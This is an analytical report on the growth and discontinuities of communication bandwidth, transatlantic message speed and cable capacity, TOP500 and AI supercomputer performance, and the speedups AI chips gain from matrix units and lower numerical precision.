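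This choice relies on hindsight. Much of the upward bend that makes the double exponential fit so well comes from fibre itself, and an engineer in 1975 had only the earlier data points. Two straight lines that meet around 1977 also describe the series, and under that interpretation fibre changed the slope of the trend.

A stronger argument against the jump is that the series leaves out intermediate systems. It has one point for each broad type of technology, but there were better coaxial cables and worse fibres than the ones it shows. The first commercial fibre system beat the best coaxial cable by a factor of only 1.6. AI Impacts allows for a factor of up to two, which is about six years of progress at the earlier rate.

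Between 1980 and 1987, the product of commercial fibre systems rose about 190-fold, which would have taken 50 years at the coaxial pace. A list that went straight from the coaxial cable of 1975 to the fibre of 1987 would show a jump equal to more than 40 years of progress at that pace. Adding the 1980 system and each later improvement divides the same gain into several smaller steps, which look more like faster growth. Fibre is a good example of a technology that starts near the existing record and then improves much faster than the incumbent.

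The other two series are weaker evidence of smoothness. The product for fibre doubled about every year in laboratory experiments from 1975 to 2000, so only an extra thousandfold gain would have counted as a discontinuity.

Wireless links show a clearer change of slope. Amaya and Magee (2008), in *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport*, found that the highest data rate of wireless systems grew by about 5 percent a year from 1895 to 1979 and by 51 percent a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, and the second is equivalent to ordinary growth of 67 percent a year. They attribute the acceleration to cellular networks, which divide an area into small cells, and found no sudden change in the level of the data rate itself. But spectral efficiency, the number of bits per second sent in each hertz of radio spectrum, improved steadily by about 15 percent a year throughout.

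### When delay jumped

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts the first telegraph cable as a 2,085-year discontinuity in the speed of a 140-character message, and the improved cable of 1866 as a 1,335-year one. AI Impacts warns that it did not thoroughly vet the data. It also counts Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, as a 1,465-year discontinuity, but that voyage came so soon after his first that there can't have been much of a trend to compare it with.

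The jump in speed from ships to telegraph cables is much harder to dispute than the cables' exact speeds, which matter little because ships had been getting faster so slowly. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word message took 10. At those rates, 140 characters, or about 23 words, would take between one and a half and four hours. Even the slower rate is a 60-fold improvement on a steamship that took ten days. For the jump to equal less than ten years of earlier progress, ships would have had to get more than about 50 percent faster every year.

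The cable carried only 6 to 15 words an hour. A ship carrying 10,000 letters of 200 words each would have averaged more than 8,000 words an hour on a ten-day crossing. For any message longer than about 1,500 to 3,600 words, the ship would also have been faster. AI Impacts acknowledges that its choice of 140 characters was somewhat arbitrary, but that length suits the telegraph well, since people paid for cables to send short, urgent news.

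No later technology could repeat this jump, because signals already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. *The Case for a DNANF 1Pb/s Trans-Atlantic Submarine Cable* (Poggiolini and Poletti, 2025) gives the delay across the Atlantic as 33 milliseconds in ordinary fibre and 22 in hollow-core fibre, where light travels mostly through air or other gas. The 22-millisecond delay is close to the minimum possible for a cable of that length.

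### The transatlantic surge and the flat years

The capacity of cables in service has grown less regularly than the laboratory records. The table lists some transatlantic cables laid since 1988. The first three figures are bit rates for a single signal, so a cable with several fibre pairs could carry a few times as much.

| Cable | Year | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| TAT-8 | 1988 | 280 Mbit/s |
| TAT-9 | 1991 | 560 Mbit/s |
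| TAT-12 | 1995 | 5 Gbit/s |
| AC-1 | 1998 | 80 Gbit/s |
| VSNL Transatlantic | 2001 | 2.56 Tbit/s |
| Anjana | 2024 | about 500 Tbit/s |

Capacity rose 32-fold between AC-1 and the VSNL cable, doubling about every seven months. Between the VSNL cable and Anjana, it doubled only about every three years on average. AI Impacts found faster growth between 1996 and 2001, followed by about 15 years of stagnation, and speculates that both may be due to heavy telecommunications investment during the dot-com bubble.

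The flat years were probably due mostly to weak demand for new cables rather than slow technical progress. When demand growth slowed in 2001, builders had already laid far more capacity than customers needed, so few companies had a reason to pay for a new ocean cable. Meanwhile, laboratories kept setting records, and in 2011 researchers sent 64 Tbit/s through 320 kilometres of a single fibre.

The technology may also have contributed to the cycle. *Technology-Driven Cable Market Cycles* (Chesnoy, 2026) shows that the length of submarine cable laid per year has varied more than tenfold since 1987. Chesnoy argues that each new technology sets off a boom, and that orders then fall, partly because customers wait for the next one. In the early 1990s, for example, some buyers delayed orders because they expected optical amplifiers.

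A list of new cables also exaggerates the stagnation because owners can upgrade old ones. They leave the fibre and amplifiers on the seabed and install new equipment at each end to send more bits through them. A fibre from the early 2000s designed for 50 channels of 10 Gbit/s could later carry about 2 Tbit/s across the Atlantic, four times its original capacity. For this reason, SubTel Forum's *Submarine Telecoms Industry Report* (2026) distinguishes the capacity a cable's design allows from its lit capacity, which is what the installed equipment can send, and from commercial demand.

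On land, too, technology advanced faster in the laboratory than in the network. *Growth in the “New Economy”*, an analysis of American bandwidth in the 1990s, shows that growth in the length of fibre in the United States slowed from about 25 percent a year at the start of the decade to about 18 percent at the end, even as laboratory capacity per fibre was growing faster than ever.

### How much one fibre can carry

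In 1948 Claude Shannon derived the maximum capacity of a link with a simple form of noise:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S the signal power and N the noise power. More power always helps by this formula, though less and less. Raising S/N from 100 to 200 increases capacity by only 15 percent.

In glass fibre, more power eventually does harm. Bright light slightly changes how fast light travels through the glass, so strong signals distort themselves and their neighbours. Engineers often treat this distortion as extra noise that grows with the cube of the signal power P:

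effective signal-to-noise ratio = P / (N + kP³)

where k depends on the fibre and the length of the link. The best power is the one at which the distortion equals half of the ordinary noise. Doubling the power from there multiplies the distortion by eight and lowers the ratio by 40 percent.

An estimate based on this effect puts the maximum at about 16 bits per second per hertz over 1,000 kilometres, counting both polarisations. At that rate, a single-mode fibre with a band of 12.5 terahertz could carry about 200 Tbit/s. A wider band or a shorter link would allow more. This nonlinear Shannon limit is not a proven maximum, and according to *Spectral Efficiency Expression for the Non-Linear Schrödinger Channel* (2025), the ultimate theoretical limit of fibre is still unknown.

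Undersea cables run short of power well before they reach this limit. Their repeaters are powered from shore through the cable, which can supply about 18 kilowatts. Spreading that power over many fibres increases total capacity, because capacity grows in proportion to the number of fibres but only with the logarithm of the power in each. A fibre with an S/N of 15 carries 4 bits per second per hertz in each polarisation. If two fibres share the same power, each has an S/N of 7.5 and carries 3.1 bits, so together they carry 54 percent more. Chip designers made a similar choice when they replaced one fast core with several slower ones.

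Anjana follows this approach, with 24 fibre pairs that each carry only about 21 Tbit/s. Another option is to put several cores in one fibre. In 2012 a laboratory sent about 1,000 Tbit/s through 52 kilometres of 12-core fibre. *389.3-Tb/s 1017-km C-band Transmission over Field-Installed 12-Coupled-Core Fiber Cable* (2025) reports what was then the highest capacity in a cable installed on land, 455 Tbit/s over 53.5 kilometres and 389 Tbit/s over 1,017 kilometres. The 455 Tbit/s is less than half the 2012 laboratory figure, but the trial also used less than half the optical bandwidth. Its cable had many splices and connectors, and part of it hung in the open air.

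Hollow-core fibre could remove the limit on distance between repeaters, because it distorts signals very little and its best samples lose less light than glass. Poggiolini and Poletti calculate that a transatlantic cable with 26 such fibres could carry 1,000 Tbit/s in each direction, about twice as much as Anjana. It would need 32 repeaters rather than 80 to 100, because they would be 200 kilometres apart instead of 60 to 70.

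The calculation assumes a loss of about 0.06 decibels per kilometre across the whole ocean, while the best published results were about 0.11, over short stretches. One cable would also need about 170,000 kilometres of hollow-core fibre, and the researchers guess that total production in 2024 was a few thousand kilometres. Even if manufacturers solved these problems, the first cable would probably only double the present record capacity.

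### What a bit costs to send

Capacity records don't show what buyers pay. On major international routes, the median price of leasing a 100 Gbit/s wavelength fell by 11 percent a year between late 2021 and late 2024, according to TeleGeography's *The State of the Network* (2026). In late 2024, a wavelength from Johannesburg to London cost $32,272 a month, 5.9 times as much as one from London to New York. The London to New York price was therefore about $5,500 a month, or 5.5 cents per Mbit/s.

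How fast prices fall depends heavily on local competition. The price fell 25 percent a year between Miami and São Paulo, where buyers expected a large new cable, but only 2 percent a year between Marseille and Singapore, where political obstacles had delayed construction. A global average can look smooth even when prices on individual routes stall and then drop as new cables open.

The price of internet transit, in which a provider carries a customer's traffic to the rest of the internet, has fallen somewhat faster. Boudreau (2026), in *IP Transit Pricing in 2026*, reports that the price of a 100 Gbit/s port fell 17 percent a year from mid-2023 to mid-2026 across major cities, but only 11 to 13 percent in hubs such as London and New York. The lowest offers were 3 cents per Mbit/s per month.

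Price falls of 11 and 17 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, double the capacity a dollar buys every six and four years respectively. That is slow for information technology, for which Amaya and Magee cite long-run improvement of 19 to 37 percent a year across several measures. In the same logarithmic terms, these price falls correspond to about 12 and 19 percent a year.

These figures somewhat understate the gains for buyers who move to faster connections. In 2026 a 400 Gbit/s port cost on average 3.5 times as much as a 100 Gbit/s port, so capacity was 12.5 percent cheaper per Gbit/s. TeleGeography's *400G* forecasts that prices for 400 Gbit/s wavelengths will fall 16 percent a year from 2025 to 2032, or about 70 percent in total.

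Lease prices are also a poor measure of what the largest users pay for bandwidth. TeleGeography estimates that content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta accounted for almost three-quarters of international bandwidth use in 2024, and at least 80 percent across the Atlantic. These companies increasingly invest in their own cables, so their cost per bit depends on construction costs and how fully they use the capacity.

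## Supercomputer performance and its slowdown

A supercomputer connects thousands of processors through a fast network so that they can work on one problem. Its speed depends on how many processors the owner can afford as well as how good each one is, so speed alone is weak evidence about price-performance. But few parts of computing have been measured so regularly. Twice a year since June 1993, the TOP500 project has used the same test to rank the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit results.

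### The LINPACK test

The test, LINPACK, measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of simultaneous linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving *n* equations takes about

operations = (2/3) × *n*³

and the machine's score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. Twenty million equations need about 5.3 × 10²¹ operations. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the list since June 2026, would need about 40 minutes at its score of 2.2 exaflops. An exaflops is a billion billion operations a second, or a billion gigaflops.

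The equations fill a table of only *n*² numbers, so for large *n* the machine does many operations on each number it moves, and its processors rarely wait for data. Many scientific programs do much less arithmetic per number, and a companion test, HPCG, resembles them more closely. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), LineShine is five times as fast as Japan's 2020 machine, Fugaku, on LINPACK but only 38 percent faster on HPCG. Users of such scientific programs have therefore gained much less speed than the increase in LINPACK scores.

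### The top machine, the 500th and the sum

The top score depends on a single purchase, so it stays flat until someone installs a faster machine, then jumps. The 500th score reflects hundreds of purchases and rises a little whenever new machines push out the slowest ones, so it has no large steps. The sum of all 500 scores grows more smoothly than the top score but less smoothly than the 500th, since LineShine alone supplies 11 percent of it.

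The top score rose from 59.7 gigaflops in June 1993 to 280,600 in November 2006, or about 87 percent a year. Because the top score rises in steps, this rate depends on the end date, even over 13 years. The 2006 leader, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had reached the same score a year earlier, and ending the calculation then would give 97 percent a year.

The next table gives ordinary growth rates calculated from the published lists.

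| Period | Top machine (% a year) | 500th machine (% a year) | Sum (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993–November 2006 | 87 | 92 | 82 |
| November 2006–November 2013 | 98 | 71 | 84 |
| November 2013–November 2020 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| November 2020–November 2026 | 31 | 14 | 42 |

Performance growth slowed first for the 500th-ranked machine, while the top machine and the combined performance of all 500 kept their pace until about 2013. This may be why studies disagree about when the slowdown began. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) finds a clear break in 2013, after which performance roughly doubled every two years. It also cites a 2015 study by TOP500's authors, which dated the slowdown from 2008 but covered only machines without accelerators such as GPUs.

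Since 2020 the sum has grown much faster than the 500th score because performance has risen faster among larger machines than at the bottom of the list. In November 2026 the 100th machine was eight times as fast as the 500th, according to the figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

The bottom of the TOP500 list is rising slowly because few new machines are joining it. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new machines on the November list, the fewest ever. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 on the list a year earlier. At 27 per list, with two lists a year, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years.

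### More machine or better machine

The same gain in performance can be split in several ways:

performance = number of chips × speed per chip

performance = power × performance per watt

performance = spending × performance per dollar

LineShine is about 7,800 times as fast as Blue Gene/L was in November 2006. The table splits this gain by cores, chips and power.

| Unit | Change in number of units | Change in speed per unit |
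|---|---|---|
| Core | 105-fold rise | 75-fold rise |
| Chip | 31% fall | 11,000-fold rise |
| Megawatt | 30-fold rise | 260-fold rise |

Blue Gene/L had 131,072 cores on 65,536 chips and drew about 1.4 megawatts. LineShine has 13.8 million cores on about 45,000 chips and draws 42 megawatts. Its clock is only about twice as fast, but each core can do 128 operations per clock cycle instead of four. Most of the gain therefore came from more cores per chip and more arithmetic per core, which help only if the problem can be divided into parts that run in parallel.

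Splitting performance growth into growth in power and growth in performance per watt gives some idea of why the top supercomputer improved more slowly after 2013. China's Tianhe-2, the leader at that time, drew about 18 megawatts. Between Blue Gene/L and Tianhe-2, the leader's power grew 43 percent a year and its performance per watt grew 38 percent. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, power grew 7 percent a year and performance per watt 29 percent. On these figures, slower growth in power explains about four-fifths of the slowdown, which suggests that owners were no longer increasing the size of their machines as quickly.

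However, Blue Gene/L used unusually little power for its time. If the comparison starts with the fastest supercomputer of 2002, which drew about 3.2 megawatts, slower growth in power use explains only about 30 percent of the slowdown. Both scale and technology evidently contributed, but data from a few record machines isn't enough to determine how much each did.

Higher spending can hide a stall in price-performance. If performance per dollar doubles one year and stays flat the next, a supercomputer owner who doubles the budget in the second year still sees performance double in both years. TOP500 doesn't record prices, so its charts can't show when price-performance has stalled.

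Frontier and El Capitan, two American supercomputers that have led the list, cost about $600 million each, so comparing them gives a rough check on price-performance. Frontier entered the list at 1.10 exaflops in June 2022, and El Capitan at 1.74 in November 2024. LINPACK performance per dollar therefore rose about 20 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in a little under four years.

A new record holder can be less energy-efficient than the supercomputer it overtakes. LineShine is 22 percent faster than El Capitan but uses 42 percent more power, so it does about 15 percent fewer operations per joule.

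### Leaps and how long they lasted

The table shows some of the largest leaps on the list, along with the two most recent changes of leader. It compares each machine's first winning score with the best score on the previous list.

| Machine | First list as leader | Gain over previous leader | Time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 2.9-fold | 3.5 years |
| Earth Simulator | June 2002 | 5.0-fold | 2.5 years |
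| K computer | June 2011 | 3.2-fold | 1 year |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 2.7-fold | 2 years |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 2.8-fold | 2 years |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| El Capitan | November 2024 | 1.4-fold | 1.5 years |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 1.2-fold | still leading |

The largest leap came with the Earth Simulator, which NEC built in Japan for climate research. It scored 35.9 teraflops (thousands of gigaflops) on LINPACK, against 7.2 for the American ASCI White. The gain was fivefold because the Earth Simulator's theoretical peak was 3.3 times as high and it achieved 88 percent of that peak, while ASCI White achieved 59 percent of its own.

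At 87 percent a year, the Earth Simulator's fivefold gain over ASCI White equals about 2.6 years of progress, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts uses as its threshold for a discontinuity. The previous record had also fallen below the trend. A line drawn from the 1993 record to the 2006 record reaches about 17 teraflops in June 2002. ASCI White scored less than half of that, and the Earth Simulator scored about twice as much. The line reached the Earth Simulator's score in late 2003, a year before Blue Gene/L took the lead.

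Much of the leap came from higher spending. The Earth Simulator reportedly cost about $350 million and ASCI White about $110 million, so performance per dollar improved only about 1.6-fold. The two figures may not cover the same items, but a government can clearly get a record-setting computer well ahead of the trend by spending more.

### The machines that companies build for AI

Private AI clusters are mostly missing from the list. Companies have little reason to submit, because a LINPACK run takes up machine time they could use to train or run AI models. LINPACK is also a poor test of these clusters, since AI developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, on which their chips are much faster.

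*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, compiled from public reports. Its main growth rates come from the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

| Property of leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Performance in 16-bit arithmetic | 2.5-fold |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold |
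| Performance per chip | 1.6-fold |
| Power | 2.0-fold |
| Performance per watt | 1.34-fold |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold |

Performance doubled every nine months. Dividing that growth by the growth in cost shows that performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets therefore account for about 70 percent of the growth in performance.

A few of the leading machines show the same pattern more starkly.

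| Leading machine | Date | 16-bit exaflops | Hardware cost | Exaflops per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | June 2019 | 3.5 | $200 million | 17 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 14 | $600 million | 24 |
| Meta GenAI 2024a | June 2024 | 24 | $900 million | 27 |
| xAI Colossus | March 2025 | 198 | $7 billion | 28 |

Performance rose 57-fold in under six years, but performance per dollar rose only about 1.6-fold. The 1.6-fold figure probably understates technical progress, because Summit's government buyer reportedly got its GPUs for about half the usual price. It is also uncertain, because Pilz and colleagues expect most of their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost, a margin larger than the 1.6-fold gain.

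Colossus was eight times as fast as the leader nine months earlier, a bigger leap than the Earth Simulator's. It also cost almost eight times as much, so performance per dollar hardly changed. The leap may have been less sudden than it looks, since the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and could be missing machines in between.

Pilz and colleagues contrast their 2.5-fold annual growth with 1.45-fold for the TOP500 leader from 1994 to 2023. They derive the lower rate from a doubling time of 1.87 years in Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), in *Green HPC*. That rate doesn't match the list itself, where the leader's score grew about 1.7-fold a year between 1993 and 2023. But the contrast holds for recent years, because the top LINPACK score grew only about 1.5-fold a year from early 2019, when Summit led, to early 2025, when El Capitan did.

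If the AI trends continued to 2030, the leading machine would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues think power will be the main obstacle. Growth seems to have kept up with the trend so far. The trend implies that the leading machine would be equivalent to about 900,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by November 2026. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the two largest known sites together had the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s at that time.

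### Technology, money or missing machines

The end of Dennard scaling around 2004 is a plausible cause of the earliest slowdown, which began a few years later. GPUs then helped the largest machines keep improving at the same pace for some years, but they made programming harder.

Energy efficiency on LINPACK has also improved slowly in recent years. The most efficient machine on the list did 4.5 gigaflops per watt in late 2013 and 65.4 in 2023, a gain of 31 percent a year. By 2026 the best figure was 73.3, only 12 percent higher after three years. One likely reason is that chip designers now favour the lower-precision arithmetic that AI customers want. On a version of LINPACK that uses lower precision for most of the calculation, LineShine, the overall leader, ranks fourth with 7.9 exaflops, compared with 16.7 for El Capitan.

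TOP500 attributes the 2026 drought to a shift in where hardware goes rather than to slower technical progress. ITPro reports that AI companies have made memory and other parts hard for everyone else to get. TOP500 adds that five American companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

The AI boom began too late to explain the whole slowdown. TOP500 (2020) already described a flattening growth curve and the fewest new entries until then. Most of the decline in the leader's growth rate had also happened by that point.

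Changes in who submits machines have distorted the list's figures in both directions. The Next Platform complained in *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* that many of the 227 Chinese entries on one list were machines at internet companies that hardly counted as supercomputers. These entries raised both the list's total performance and the score of the 500th machine. Pilz and colleagues report that Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions, although LineShine has since appeared on the list. Sunway OceanLight, the Chinese machine that leads their dataset in mid-2021, never entered the list.

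Colossus gives an idea of how much the machines missing from the list matter. Microsoft's Eagle, which is on the list, scored 0.56 exaflops with about 14,400 H100 chips. At the same speed per chip, Colossus's 200,000 chips would have scored about 7.8 exaflops in March 2025, more than four times El Capitan's score. That estimate is probably too high, because larger machines tend to lose some efficiency. But with that score on the list, the record would have grown about 94 percent a year from November 2020, slightly faster than it did before 2006.

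The missing machines could therefore explain the slow growth of the top score since 2020, but not the slowdown between 2013 and 2020. Including them wouldn't have made LINPACK performance cheaper. By Pilz and colleagues' cost estimates, Colossus would have delivered about 1.1 exaflops per billion dollars, while El Capitan delivered 2.9.

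## Specialised chips and lower numerical precision

AI clusters look expensive on LINPACK partly because LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers, while chip makers design AI accelerators for much shorter ones. Nvidia's H100 does about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, but about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Some of that gap comes from the shorter numbers and some from circuits that do only matrix arithmetic. Neural networks can use both, so they got a large speedup that most other programs did not.

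### Why shorter numbers take less space

Chips usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating-point form:

value = ± significand × 2^exponent

In a floating-point number, the significand holds the digits and the exponent sets the position of the point. To multiply two of these numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the significands. As in long multiplication on paper, it multiplies every digit of one significand by every digit of the other, so two *n*-bit significands need *n*² one-bit products. The area of a multiplier therefore grows roughly with the square of the significand's length. FP32 has a 24-bit significand and FP16 has an 11-bit one, so an FP32 multiplier needs about 24²/11², or 4.8, times the area of an FP16 multiplier.

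| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits | Multipliers that fit in the area of one for FP32 | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | 1 | 0.000006% |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 4.8 | 0.05% |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 4.8 | 0.05% |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 0.4% |
| INT8 | 8 | – | 8 | 9 | depends on the number |
| FP8 (more precise version) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 36 | 6% |
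| FP4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 144 | 20% |

One bit of each floating-point significand is always 1, so the chip doesn't store it. The rounding error figures don't cover numbers too large or too small for the format.

Lower precision improves whole chips much less than it improves their multipliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput. The wires and memory that carry the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. The adders also shrink less than the multipliers, because chips usually add up the products in a longer format.

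### Matrix units

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which uses each number in many multiplications. An ordinary processor core fetches two numbers for every multiplication. Multiplying two 4-by-4 blocks takes 64 multiplications, so the core would need 128 fetches. A matrix unit loads the 32 numbers once and uses each of them four times. It also needs only one instruction for the whole block, so more of the chip can do arithmetic. Nvidia calls its matrix units tensor cores.

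The table shows peak speeds in trillions of operations per second, from Epoch AI's hardware data.

| Nvidia chip | Release | 32-bit, ordinary cores | 16-bit, ordinary cores | 16-bit, matrix units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 9.3 | 19 | – |
| V100 | June 2017 | 16 | 31 | 120 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 19 | 78 | 310 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 67 | 130 | 990 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 62 | – | 2,200 |

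On the V100, switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubled the speed, and using the chip's matrix units raised it another fourfold. From the P100 to the B200, the best 16-bit speed rose more than a hundredfold, while ordinary 32-bit speed rose less than sevenfold and fell slightly in the last generation.

### Why neural networks tolerate rounding

Each output of a neural network layer is a sum of many products, often thousands. If the rounding errors are random, they partly cancel, and the total error grows only with the square root of the number of products. A sum of products with random signs grows at about the same rate, so an error of 1 percent in each product leaves an error of about 1 percent in the total, however long the sum is. Training is also already noisy, because each step estimates the best adjustment from a small sample of the data, so a little more random error makes little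 difference.

Rounding does serious harm when it always goes in the same direction. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.008. If a weight (one of the network's adjustable numbers) is 1 and each training step should add 0.001, BF16 rounds the result back to 1 every time, so the weight never changes. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for these updates and use lower-precision numbers for the multiplications.

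A format's range matters as well as its precision. FP16 rounds numbers below about 0.00000003 to zero, and many of the adjustments computed in training are that small. To preserve them, developers can multiply them by a large constant before rounding and divide by it afterwards. BF16 mostly avoids this problem because it has as many exponent bits as FP32, though its significand is shorter. INT8 has 256 evenly spaced values and no exponent, so it works best for running trained networks, whose numbers lie in a range that developers can measure in advance.

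FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, along with their negatives. Developers make this coarse scale usable by giving each small block of numbers its own multiplier. If 16 numbers share an 8-bit multiplier, each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

The gain from shorter numbers has to run out soon. Going from 32 bits to 4 is three halvings, and going from 4 bits to 1 would be only two more. The shared multipliers also take up a larger share of the bits as the numbers get shorter. With the same blocks of 16, going from 4-bit to 2-bit numbers would reduce the total per number from 4.5 bits to 2.5, a saving of 44 percent instead of 50. Epoch AI's overview concludes that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025 and that little or no room remains below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

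### What the new formats added

Most of the speeds in Epoch AI's dataset of over 180 accelerators come from manufacturers' data sheets. Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to the speeds for each number format and compared it with the trend for ordinary FP32. On average, TF32 on matrix units was about 6 times as fast as FP32, 16-bit arithmetic 11 times and INT8 13 times. Epoch AI credits the formats and matrix units with about half of the total improvement in speed since these formats appeared.

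INT8's small lead over 16-bit arithmetic is probably due to which chips are in the data. An H100 or A100 does INT8 arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but the INT8 series also includes many small chips designed only to run trained networks.

Epoch AI also states that the H100 is 59 times as fast in INT8 as in FP32. The speeds in Epoch AI's own data give a ratio of about 30, as does its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). The higher figure probably applies when half of the weights are zero, since the chip can skip those, which doubles its advertised speed.

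A series that tracks one number format can end abruptly for reasons unrelated to progress. Nvidia's 2025 Blackwell Ultra does 160 trillion INT8 operations a second, about 1/28 as many as the 2024 B200, though its 16-bit speed is slightly higher. Nvidia presumably gave the chip space to 4-bit arithmetic, which more customers wanted.

Developers also take years to adopt a new format. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) shows that FP16 and BF16 each reached about half of new models by around the third year and became the default within five years. If FP8 follows that pattern, it would become standard for training around 2028. Training in 4 bits might follow, but it is still hard to keep stable.

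This delay spreads out the gain. If a format doubles speed and developers adopt it steadily over four years, it adds about 19 percent a year to average speed. The largest projects may adopt new formats sooner than average, because early adopters tended to train unusually large models. Evidence on these projects is limited, since Epoch AI could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models and many leading developers have stopped publishing such details.

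### Testing for a jump

Epoch AI finds that the speed of AI hardware in a given number format grew about 36 percent a year. The next table applies AI Impacts' method to the 16-bit speeds above. The speed used for the P100 is that of its ordinary cores, and the speeds used for the other chips are those of their matrix units.

| New chip | Gain over the previous one | Years since the previous one | Years of progress at 36% a year | Years ahead of trend |
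|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 6.3-fold | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| A100 | 2.6-fold | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| H100 | 3.2-fold | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| B200 | 2.2-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The V100 was a large improvement, but it fell well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A developer who adopted it and switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic at the same time would have gained about 13-fold in speed, which was 7 years ahead of the trend. Most developers took longer to switch. Nvidia's flagship chips have also become more expensive with every generation, so the gain per dollar was smaller than the gain in speed.

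Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which the company began using in its data centres in 2015, came closer to a discontinuity. Its main component was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. In 2017, Norman Jouppi and his colleagues at Google reported that it ran the company's neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast as a server CPU or GPU of the same period, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. At 36 percent a year, that gain in speed would take about 9 to 11 years.

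But the first TPU could only run trained networks, so it didn't reduce the cost of training them. Google didn't sell it, so it had no market price, and outside buyers saw no jump in price-performance. By September 2016 they could buy an Nvidia chip, the P4, with about a quarter of the TPU's peak 8-bit speed.

Specialisation raised the rate of improvement more than it caused a one-off jump, because its gains were spread over several chip generations. Transistor counts on AI chips doubled only every 2.9 years up to 2023, and clock speeds hardly changed, so much of the improvement had to come from elsewhere. In each generation, designers gave more of the chip's area to matrix units or added support for a shorter number format.

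### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI's price-performance series measures performance in bit-operations, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about the same at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second as at 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones. Halving the bits in each number therefore raises a chip's score only if it more than doubles the chip's speed.

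By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 has about 200 times the performance of the P100. It costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. The table shows how this comparison changes depending on what is counted. The last row assumes that the 200-fold figure comes from the GB300's 4-bit speed, which fits the published numbers.

| What is counted, P100 to GB300 | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Growth per dollar (% a year) |
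|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations on ordinary cores | 8.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 5 |
| 16-bit operations in the fastest units | 130-fold | 24-fold | 40 |
| Bit-operations | 200-fold | 37-fold | 47 |
| Operations, 16-bit then 4-bit | 800-fold | 150-fold | 70 |

Over nine years, the performance per dollar of these data-centre chips barely improved for programs that need ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but it rose almost a hundred times more for neural networks that tolerate 4-bit numbers.

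Readers can easily miss that a comparison mixes numerical formats. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. That implies the H100 is about 100 times as fast, which is the ratio of its 8-bit speed to the P100's 16-bit speed. With 16-bit arithmetic on both chips and the same prices, computation per dollar rises about ninefold.

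The bit-operations rate of 47 percent a year is close to the 49 percent that Epoch AI finds for all chips sold from 2023 to 2025, but the agreement is partly luck. The first figure comes from comparing two flagship chips nine years apart, while Epoch's is a spending-weighted average over 24 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Even the 91 percent rise from 2024 to 2025 equals only about 1.6 years of progress at the 49 percent rate.

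Older estimates are lower. The title of Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, gives the rate, and Epoch AI's 2023 study found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for GPUs used in machine learning, or 39 percent a year. The studies differ in several ways:

- **Number format.** FP32 figures leave out matrix units and shorter numbers. The 2023 study found that AMD's RX 7900 XTX was the best buy for FP32, while Nvidia's RTX 4090 did about ten times as many operations per dollar in INT4.
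- **What the price covers.** One Epoch AI comparison adds each chip's share of the server around it, while the current series prices the chip alone.
- **Inflation.** The current series uses consumer prices, which turn 45 percent growth into 49 percent. The comparison that includes servers uses a producer price index instead.
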